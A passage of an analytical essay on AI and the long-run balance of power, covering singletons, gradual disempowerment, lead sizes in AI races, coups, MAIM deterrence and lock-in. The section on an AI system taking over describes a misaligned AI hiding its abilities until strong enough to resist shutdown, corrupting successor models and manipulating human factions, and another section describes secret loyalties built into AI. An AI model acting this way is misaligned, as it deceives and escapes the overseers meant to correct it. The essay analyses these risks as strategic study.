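Wages could stay low in this world, since any em that asked for more would lose its job to a copy that didn't. The balance of power might not be stable, because a group of ems descended from the same person might trust each other unusually well and come to dominate. Hanson thought the period might last only a year or two by the calendar before something else replaced it, though that could feel like thousands of years to a fast em.

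Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, and AI has advanced by other methods, so Hanson's scenario now looks unlikely to come first. But the argument about copying applies equally to any AI system that can own property and pay for its own hardware.

### Agreement on a few dangers

Independent powers could also agree to binding rules on a few matters, such as engineered plagues or the most dangerous AI research, and compete freely on everything else. A weak form of this already exists in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power. It withholds that help from those it judges to be building weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has no army to stop them.

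Assadi discusses several ways to make such promises more binding. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they cheated. They might also build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without taking further orders from either side.

Each side has to trust a machine that its rival helped to design, and a programming contest in 2015 shows how hard this could be. Contestants had to write innocent-looking software that would inspect nuclear warheads but secretly help a country to cheat. The winning program changed how much data the inspection analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

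A partial order can also fail by becoming too strong. An agency able to stop any country from building a forbidden weapon could probably force countries to do other things, and might become a singleton without anyone having voted for one. Leaving enforcement to the members, as the fishers of Alanya did, avoids that danger but makes it easier for a powerful member to cheat. The arrangement seems most likely to last when violations are easy to see and no single violation is catastrophic, conditions that engineered plagues and secret AI projects don't meet.

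### Whether competition erodes what people value

Competition can push a society into conditions that hardly anyone in it would have chosen. Assadi's main example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but a given area could feed more people when farmed, so farmers tended to win fights over land.

Bostrom's 2004 paper applies this idea to the far future. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds find it efficient to buy arithmetic, language and finally decision-making from specialised modules. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves are outcompeted, until the economy is very productive but no one in it is conscious. In another, conscious minds survive but have time only for work, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete.

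A small disadvantage would be enough if it lasted. Suppose two societies start with equal wealth, and one grows by 2% a year while the other spends a little more on enjoyment and grows by 1.9%. After a thousand years, the second society has 27% of their combined wealth, and after five thousand it has less than 1%. But it becomes more than a hundred million times richer in the first thousand years, so its members might reasonably feel they had not lost. Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster, because the other society would have taken resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives.

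He thinks only a singleton could prevent this. A single country could tax the unconscious modules and subsidise conscious minds, but it would then fall behind countries that didn't. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could adopt such a policy without falling behind.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out how competition would affect settlers in space. Each settlement launches N probes, and on average one in A survives the journey, so each settlement founds an average of N/A new ones. If N/A were above 1 at the front of the expansion, some settlers could give up part of that growth to travel faster, and their descendants would become the new front. So in the long run, the settlers at the front move at the highest average speed at which N/A is still 1, and devote all their resources to doing so.

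This selection could be extreme. If only one in a trillion ordinary probes survives a journey, then one in a million would survive among probes twice as good at penetrating dust and radiation, and one in a thousand among probes four times as good. Settlers who saved resources for other purposes could not stay at the front.

Hanson assumes that settlers have varied values, that nobody enforces property rights in new territory, and that the process continues long enough for selection to dominate. In a later essay (2008), he wrote that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races* adds that if probes travel very long distances, few generations separate the start of the expansion from its end, so selection has much less time to work.

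Another reply, which Assadi credits to Carl Shulman, is that a patient civilisation could expand as fast as anyone and pursue its own values later. Its probes would need only some extra instructions about what to do at the end. If these slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. This is a strong answer to Hanson's argument if settlers can copy their goals without error and defend what they have taken. It also weakens Bostrom's argument, because a society that saves its enjoyment for later doesn't have to grow more slowly now.

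Assadi thinks three things could each prevent an unchosen future of this kind: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a large advantage for defence. If the future would certainly be unchosen without any of them, the probability of an unchosen future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of no large defensive advantage if both are missing should put that probability at 18% or more. Assadi doesn't endorse particular numbers. An unchosen future need not be bad, since plenty of what people now enjoy came from competition that nobody planned.

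### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control much sooner, and without a war or a coup. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. In a typical story, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they no longer need anything from people. Replacing one of the companies wouldn't help, because another would take over its part in the process.

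*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people to do the work. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers, most of whom earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

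If AI does the work that institutions now need people for, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries where the government lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. People might stay rich for a while, but each remedy could make them more dependent on something else. For instance, if governments tax AI companies and give everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, the companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

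*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses real conversations with AI to study a related problem on a smaller scale, in which using AI leads people to act in ways that don't reflect their own values. It treats this problem as less permanent and less structural than the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence, a much stronger condition than heavy reliance on AI.

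The main objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that people would own the AI. Shareholders don't want to lose their companies, and politicians don't want to lose power, so they would ask their AI systems for advice and stop before they lost control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts the important point that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive in order to survive. But he finds the argument convincing only if AI systems don't do what their owners want, or if a few people end up with most of the power.

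Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe societies sliding towards disaster with almost no opposition. In practice, people who expected to lose their jobs and influence would organise, strike or vote for restrictions, perhaps long before AI could replace them. Jedlička expects this conflict to change the path of AI, though not necessarily for the better. The objection is convincing for the next decade or so, but weakens once machines do most of the work and policing, because strikes and protests then lose much of their force.

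Much of the dispute depends on how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep people in charge. Suppose two companies compete, and one lets its AI make every decision while the other waits a day for human approval. The cautious company will probably lose. But if its owners can tell a reliable AI what they want and leave the details to it, they give up almost nothing, much like Shulman's patient settlers. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a serious risk mainly if AI systems are unreliable or most people own no share of them, both of which seem quite possible.

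A singleton wouldn't solve this by itself. A world government that needed no workers or soldiers would have even less reason to listen to its citizens, since they couldn't move to another country.

### All eggs in one basket

A singleton could end arms races, prevent a wasteful race to settle space, and decide how to share the benefits of AI before anyone has them. It could also stop a single reckless group from building something that kills everyone.

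The main drawback of a singleton, as Bostrom says, is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad. When one country fails today, its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and better-run countries show its citizens that they could be governed differently. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a worldwide totalitarian state could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Even a well-meaning singleton might decay, as companies and legal systems often do when nothing competes with them.

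Suppose any government has a 20% chance of turning terrible. With one world government, the chance that everyone lives under a terrible one is 20%. With ten independent governments, that chance is about one in ten million, but there is an 89% chance that at least one of them is terrible. Ten governments are much safer than one if the good ones can contain the bad ones and take in their refugees, but much more dangerous if one bad government can release a plague that kills everybody.

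If the ten governments tend to fail together, for example because they all rely on the same AI system or copy each other's methods of surveillance, a divided world would offer less protection than if they failed independently. A singleton could try to get some of that protection by keeping different societies within it, as Bostrom proposes, but whoever controlled it could later abolish them.

Creating a singleton is also dangerous, particularly if one country tries to do it by force while others can still fight back. Assadi suggests that working on coordination between independent powers may be more promising than working towards a world government. That seems right as long as the worst dangers are few enough for treaties to cover. If new ways to kill everyone became cheap and easy to hide, treaties might no longer be enough, and the case for a singleton would be much stronger.

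## How a lead in AI could become control of the world

A country or company that got far enough ahead in AI might be able to create a singleton without anyone else's consent. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Whoever has one may choose not to use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which summarizes Bostrom's chapter on this subject, readers disagreed about whether it could have succeeded. The Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so a few atomic bombs might not have defeated it.

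### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Bostrom's argument starts with a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his historical examples of technological races, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Followers would have plenty of time to copy the leader if a takeoff lasted decades, but if it lasted weeks, the leader could finish before anyone else starts. Even a follower that starts before the leader finishes might not catch up, because the leader's progress keeps speeding up and the gap widens.

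The leader then has to use its lead to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to do this, partly because people dislike large risks. A government would probably not try to take over the world if it had a 50% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of being destroyed, but an AI that cared only about the average result might.

The argument can fail at several points. The leading project's ideas might spread, a government might regulate or seize the project, or its staff might turn against whoever is in charge. Bostrom thought AI might solve the last problem by replacing disloyal subordinates.

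### What a six-month lead is worth

Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year. At that pace, a developer with a six-month lead needs about 1.7 times less compute than its rival for the same result (1.7 is roughly the square root of 3). If the leader's research becomes ten times faster, and the rival's does so six months later, the leader makes five years of progress in those six months, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader's speed-up began. The leader then needs about 243 (3^5) times less compute than its rival for the same result.

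| Lead | Efficiency gap at the present pace | Gap at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 243 |
| 1 year | 3 | 59,000 |

Getting 1.7 times as much work from each chip helps the leader little if its rivals have more chips. Suppose the leader owns a tenth of the world's AI chips and everyone else is six months behind. If that lead lets it get 1.7 times as much work from each chip, it can do about 16% of the world's AI work. If the lead lets it get 243 times as much, it can do 96%.

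The gap might not last, though. Suppose algorithms can improve only 1,000-fold from the point where the leader's speed-up begins. The leader reaches that limit after seven and a half months, and its rival reaches it six months later. The leader is more than ten times ahead for about nine months, from roughly the end of the second month to the end of the eleventh. It would have to use its advantage quickly, in less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

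The gap also depends heavily on the length of the lead. Cutting the lead from six months to one month reduces the gap in the fast case from 243 to 2.5.

### What narrows the gap

In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that make the winner of a technological race more or less dominant. Leaks and shared standards help rivals copy the best design. Firms that buy from one another share in the winner's gains. The winner is more dominant if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if early success makes later success easier.

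Several of these factors now favour the followers in AI. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and every leading developer builds on it. Anyone can download and run the best open-weight models, which are only some months behind the leading ones. Most developers also depend on the same few chip-makers, which have good reason to sell to more than one customer.

Theft is another way to catch up. Situational Awareness, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that every month of an American lead will matter and that weak security at American companies helps China compete. One reader in the discussion of Bostrom's book pointed out that a country that abandons a shared AI project might need only some stolen thumb drives, whereas one that abandons a shared nuclear project still has to build reactors and find fissile material. The country leaving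 the AI project would also need enough chips to run the stolen software.

If AI starts to accelerate research at one company, rivals with nearly equal models should speed up soon afterwards. The size of the gap depends on how much later they start to speed up, so companies a month apart would stay fairly close even if research ran at ten times its present pace.

However, an explosion could weaken some of these forces. Automated researchers don't publish papers or take jobs with competitors. A company could also keep its best model to itself, leaving rivals with less to study. Today's rate of copying is only a rough guide to how fast rivals could copy a leader whose research is automated.

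### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected growth to spread through the economy. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart understood early how computers could help people build better computer tools, but lost most of his funding within a few years. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

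Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI could redesign the process that produces its improvements. It could also spread to thousands of times as much hardware within minutes, while the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.

Hanson found the speed of Yudkowsky's scenario hardest to believe. As he understood it, an AI might go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, which is shorter than one team's usual lead over another and the time others need to react. If a takeoff takes years, the argument for a single winner is much weaker. Hanson also warned that a project planning for its AI to take over the world could provoke a serious conflict even if the AI could not do it.

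As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have models of similar strength. So far, this supports Hanson's view that one project would not pull far ahead. But today's leading models are general, which supports Yudkowsky, who doubted that an AI could match people at something like biology research without also being able to learn many other jobs.

Yudkowsky also accepted that his view would partly fail if programmers smoothly raised an AI to average human ability while it still couldn't improve itself much. He thought this unlikely, but something close to it has happened. He was more confident that programmers couldn't keep improving such an AI well past the best humans without an intelligence explosion, and that prediction is still open. Near-parity among AI developers doesn't refute it, because a one-month lead would be decisive if a takeoff lasted a week.

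### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument in 2018. According to the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his central, testable prediction is that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. When the essay was written, world output was doubling about every 25 years.

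His main reason is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention slightly earlier. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is superb at it, and would already be valuable. By the time anyone had superintelligence, many companies and governments would have had years of warning and would have powerful AI of their own. Nobody would be in full control, and the result would depend on ordinary political and economic competition.

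Yudkowsky replied that some inventions, such as nuclear weapons, have no weaker version that is still useful. He also pointed out that humans evolved to be able to do mathematics and build spacecraft with only about four times as many neurons as chimpanzees. Christiano answered that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it missed easy improvements. AI companies want useful products and would find such improvements sooner. This is a good reply, but it assumes that companies know which abilities to measure.

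The leading developers are similarly strong, and a long series of useful models preceded today's, which fits Christiano's view. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled also looks more like a gradual start than a sudden jump. The test remains undecided, because the world economy hasn't sped up noticeably. Yudkowsky had argued that growth figures could look normal until very late, because regulation would keep AI out of much of the economy and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

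A gradual takeoff doesn't guarantee a balance of power either. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical analogies to challenge the view that one project could win only through a sudden jump. The table of lead times partly supports him. Progress could continue at ten times the present pace for years without a jump, and a six-month lead would still become a 243-fold gap.

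### Why capability is not yet control

Small groups with a new technology usually sell it, because they gain more from wide use than from hoarding it. In a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 summary, Christiano calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same calculation, a team with a $100 billion budget, closer to the scale of today's largest developers, would need only a 100-fold gain.

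One reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce everyone. It could aim to overpower the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy, or it could steal resources. Christiano thought AI would be better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let the company seize theirs. He took more seriously the possibility that one resource could suddenly become far more important. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research became most of what mattered and nobody had expected it.

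AI research can't become most of what matters while its results depend on other people's factories and power stations. Forethought expects the winners to depend on which feedback loops drive the explosion:

| What AI improves | Who gains most | Countries most likely to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of AI chips and algorithms | The United States |
| Software and chip technology | These owners and the companies that supply the chip industry | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
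| Software, chip technology and chip production | A wider range of industrial firms | Possibly China and the Gulf states as well |

Power is most concentrated in the first case, but a leader whose only advantage is software is also the easiest to stop. Its government could send police to its data centres, and its suppliers could stop shipping chips. To gain control, it would have to use its software to acquire physical power before they acted, or persuade them not to act.

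Persuasion might be enough for an AI to take control. Commenters on Grace's summary several times brought up the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Some readers objected that the Spanish had help from disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo thought the allies made the comparison better. An AI could similarly advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterwards, without ever using an army of robots against people.

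The comparison is limited because the empires had no warning and no experience of Europeans, while governments have been reading about AI takeovers for years. But it shows that counting soldiers and factories can be misleading if one side understands the other's internal divisions much better.

### A state that outgrows the rest

A country could come to dominate the world through production alone. Forethought uses "industrial explosion" to mean very rapid growth driven by AI and robots that build more factories and robots. Whether this would let one country outgrow the others depends on whether growth keeps accelerating.

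Suppose a country with 25% of world output starts such an explosion a year before everyone else. If output doubles every year, the country's share rises to 40% in the first year and then stays there, because the others grow just as fast once they start. If instead successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, the leader's output grows 16-fold in less than two years, before the others have finished their first doubling. The leader then produces about three-quarters of the world's output without having invaded any other country.

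This example depends on factories that can double output in six weeks, which nobody is close to building. Other countries would also have more than a year to notice, and could copy the robots, refuse to sell minerals, or threaten war. The leader would need to keep its technology secret and find enough energy and raw materials at home or from willing sellers. Because this route is slower and more visible, it seems less likely to surprise other countries, but it also seems harder to reverse, since the leader would end up with real factories and weapons.

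### A small group that takes over a state

Seizing a government by force has so far required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the country running, and enough of them have to believe that the coup will succeed. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection against coups by replacing those people.

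A lead in AI could help a few people take control in at least three ways. The head of a state or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to one person and ignore the law. Someone could secretly build loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems could pass the loyalties on to successors they help build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

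A group that seizes a country this way only needs to be ahead of its fellow citizens, not the rest of the world. A president or the head of an AI company could be far ahead of them even if several countries had equally good models. Having several developers with nearly equal models therefore protects against this route less than against the others. It helps mainly if a country's army and police use systems from several suppliers that can check one another.

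A group that took over one state would still have to hold the country together and then face other nuclear powers before it could control the world. But if the country already led in AI, the group would inherit that lead and could use it without worrying about objections from voters or courts.

How likely a lead in AI is to become control of the world depends on how quickly armed forces replace people with machines. A government that automates only its office work still needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. If it also automated its army, it could act without them unless the law and the machines' design prevented this.

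### An AI system that takes over

A misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, might try to gain control for itself. Copies of one system could share the same goals, so they might need less trust and secrecy than human conspirators. If companies used the system throughout their research, it might also influence its successors. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones.

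If such a system expected people to shut it down on learning its goals, it would have a reason to act less capable than it was until it was strong enough to resist. But AI abilities are uneven, so it might be exposed before then. One participant in the 2014 discussion imagined a hedge fund whose secret AI had become superb at hacking and trading. In this scenario, other traders would notice the fund's extraordinary profits, and investigators would arrive long before the AI had learned to influence generals or build weapons.

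Several AI projects of similar strength would make a takeover by any one system harder, since the others could help detect it. They would offer much less protection if they all shared the same flaw, or if rival systems could make a deal that harms people. An AI takeover requires AI that has harmful goals, hides them successfully and can act on them in the physical world, but it doesn't require greedy leaders or a divided government. The ability to act in the physical world seems the furthest from being met of these conditions.

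### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Countries that expect to lose a race may try to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a deterrence strategy on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this.

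A country facing a rival's superintelligence has a real incentive to attack first. As *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* explains, the country can't know what it will be up against, but it knows that waiting may leave it unable to act, so war might look like the safer choice. Israel set some precedent in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent Iraq from building weapons.

Critics doubt that the nuclear analogy holds. A company's switch to automated research could be harder to detect than a missile launch, because its data centres might look no different from outside. States may also disagree about which projects are dangerous enough to attack. If rivals need two months to detect an intelligence explosion and agree on a response, a project running at ten times the present pace would improve its algorithms about sixfold in that time. Sabotage might only delay the leader,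 and might lead it to hide or defend its data centres better.

Deterrence by sabotage also gives each side a reason to strike early. Nuclear powers can wait because each could still retaliate after an attack, but a country that expects to lose its power to sabotage could lose its chance to act if it waits. The strategy therefore seems most useful for discouraging an open race between countries that can watch each other's data centres, and least useful for a sudden intelligence explosion driven by software.

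Treaties might work no better. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control suits this technology badly and proposes alternatives, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. It also considers whether advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If it mainly did that, many dangerous actors would be a bigger worry than a single winner.

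### Whether any of this requires an explosion

The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. One of the arguments he reviews is a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit takes more resources. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

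Smith's doubt is well founded for some routes to control. A coup needs AI that can reliably do the work of soldiers and officials, and twenty years of steady progress could produce that just as two years of explosive progress could. A misaligned AI would be dangerous because of its goals and abilities, however long it took to acquire them. Even the route through industry depends on how quickly factories can multiply, and an explosion in software might do little to speed that up.

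An intelligence explosion matters most for how far one developer can get ahead of the others and how much time everyone else has to respond. Without one, a company with a six-month lead has algorithms 1.7 times as efficient as its rivals', which is far too little to take control of the world. But a government could still replace its police with machines that obey only its leader, and it could buy them from a company that has no lead over its rivals.

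## Whether a world order could last for millennia

Whoever took control of the world might still lose it, since almost every state that has ever existed is gone. People who think a future order could last far longer mostly point to AI, because it might remove the usual reasons governments fall.

### Kinds of lock-in

Lock-in has so far meant that some feature of civilisation becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that this definition leaves out an important case, in which a dictator could change every law tomorrow but never wants to. The laws would last just as long.

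*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) avoids the problem by defining lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature becomes locked in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a realistic chance afterwards. That moment can come long before the outcome. If winning a war made it nearly certain that the winner's religion would dominate the world a thousand years later, the lock-in would have happened when the war ended.

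Several different things can become permanent in this way:

| What lasts | Invented example | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers | A dictator who doesn't age stays in power for ten thousand years | The dictator's mind, and so any policy |
| Values | Everyone with power wants to spread the same religion | Who rules, and by what methods |
| Institutions | Machines enforce a constitution that requires elections | Who wins, and what the voters care about |
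| Extinction | A plague kills every human being | Whether another intelligent species takes humanity's place |

MacAskill thinks whether values persist matters much more than whether a particular person or regime survives. He also doubts that human extinction would determine the long-run future as much as people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe.

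### Why regimes have fallen

In his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (extracts published on Econlib, 2005), Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world has just been lucky. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years before other countries defeated it.

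Caplan thinks succession is the key to a totalitarian regime's long-term survival. The regime could try to raise future leaders who never doubt its ideology by shielding them from foreign ideas, but a country that cuts itself off falls behind its rivals. If it lets them see the outside world, they may lose faith. According to Finnveden and colleagues, Caplan argues that this happened to Soviet party members, who could see that people in other societies were richer and happier. The existence of more successful countries therefore made economic failure more dangerous to the regime.

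A world government would not face this dilemma. Caplan concludes that the main technological danger is technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and that the main political danger is movement towards world government.

Some evidence suggests that the death of leaders matters less than this. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. But Sandberg looked at how long individuals rule, and Caplan's concern is what their successors do. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties both survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, and both then dropped many of their policies.

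Rulers have also lost power because their own soldiers and officials turned on them, or because new technologies changed what people believed, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Outsiders have sometimes forced change without conquest. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains how AI might help a dictator with most of these problems. Better weapons could defeat other countries, and surveillance and lie detection could expose conspirators. An AI system could keep pursuing the dictator's goals after his death. But the same technologies could also help the dictator's opponents, for instance by helping resistance movements share information.

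### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed argument that an institution could last for millions of years. They assume AGI, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The argument has four steps.

Written instructions preserve only part of what their writers wanted. For example, nobody can ask the Bible's writers about gene editing. The founder of a world order could instead store a whole AI mind that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the people whose wishes it was meant to carry out. Computers can copy such a mind exactly and correct small errors by comparing the copies. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in a particular digit between checks, the chance that at least two have that digit wrong is about three in a trillion. Keeping the copies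 on different continents prevents a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

AI systems that shared the institution's goal could carry it out by doing the work of its soldiers, officials and engineers. They wouldn't age, and they would have no reason to join a coup.

**Preventing drift.** An AI system's goals might gradually change as it learns about the world. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested state, or have them supervised by copies that had learned less and so had less opportunity to drift. For an important decision, it could consult fresh copies of the original mind. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

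**Removing outside threats.** An institution with overwhelming military and economic power could stop anyone from building a rival. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so having an AI watch one person all the time would have cost nearly $90,000 a year. The price of computation has fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. At that rate, the same surveillance would cost roughly $300 to $15,000 a year after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could probably manage with much less surveillance, as long as it controlled the most destructive weapons and access to space.

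MacAskill adds that a future dictator might not need to spy on anyone if most of the population were artificial minds, because the regime could design them to support it.

All of this requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to build them. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. It could be slow and expensive to run, because a dominant institution could ban better systems that it didn't trust. Its values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, since the founders might still prefer it to an endless series of human successors. If people build powerful AI without solving even this easier version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to rule the world, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

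If most of the world's powers agreed to set up such an institution, they think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years. They focus on whether this is feasible and say much less about whether anyone would want to do it.

Holden Karnofsky had earlier made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he counted lock-in among the weakest parts of that case and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of what was missing, but it relies on reasoning about systems that don't exist. Today's kind of language model is less than ten years old, so there is no direct evidence of how well an AI's goals would hold up over a century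 of work.

### How low the yearly risk has to be

If a world order has the same 1% chance of ending every year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

| Chance of ending each year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
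| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A world order has an even chance of lasting a thousand years if its yearly risk of ending is about 0.07%. For a million years, the risk has to be below one in 1.4 million. People who agree that AI would make regimes more stable can therefore still disagree about whether one could last for millennia, depending on how low they think the yearly risk can go.

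*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied methods for studying human ageing to 324 premodern states over five millennia (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*). A state's risk of ending rises for about two centuries and then levels off, whereas a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. Some states last for millennia. This suggests that old age doesn't make a state's collapse inevitable, though the levelling off may partly reflect the early collapse of weaker states. Still, a state with a 50% chance of surviving each two-century period would have only about a 3% chance of lasting a thousand years.

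The risk might not stay constant, however. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in each of these periods. It then has about a 48% chance of lasting 1,270 years and a 17% chance of lasting 1.3 million. If the risk also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the government never falls is about 81%.

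These figures show that a government doesn't need to be permanent when it starts, or even have the technology to become permanent. But they depend on the assumption that each period of power makes the next, longer one at least as safe. Past rulers also used their power to protect themselves, but they generally ran out of ways to reduce the risk.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also makes long survival more likely than the average risk would imply. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. The order then has about a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years, because it almost certainly survives if the lower figure is right. Calculating from the average risk, about 0.5%, would wrongly give a chance of less than 1%. Anyone who thinks lasting control is very unlikely therefore has to be confident that the yearly risk can't be made tiny.

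Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. If he gave such a government a 10% chance of emerging, for example, that would imply a 50% chance of it lasting that long, or a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07%. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1%. Neither figure includes more benign kinds of lasting order.

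### Copies that disagree and instructions that go out of date

Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but programmers have to keep changing it until it becomes too tangled to maintain.

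Copying helps a lot if errors are independent. If each of eleven copies has a 1% chance of drifting from the original goal, the chance that a majority drifts is less than one in two billion. But a vote among the copies is useless if one persuasive argument or hidden flaw affects them all in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving copies the evidence in different orders and having less-informed copies check the others. This would catch some shared mistakes, but not any that were already in the original.

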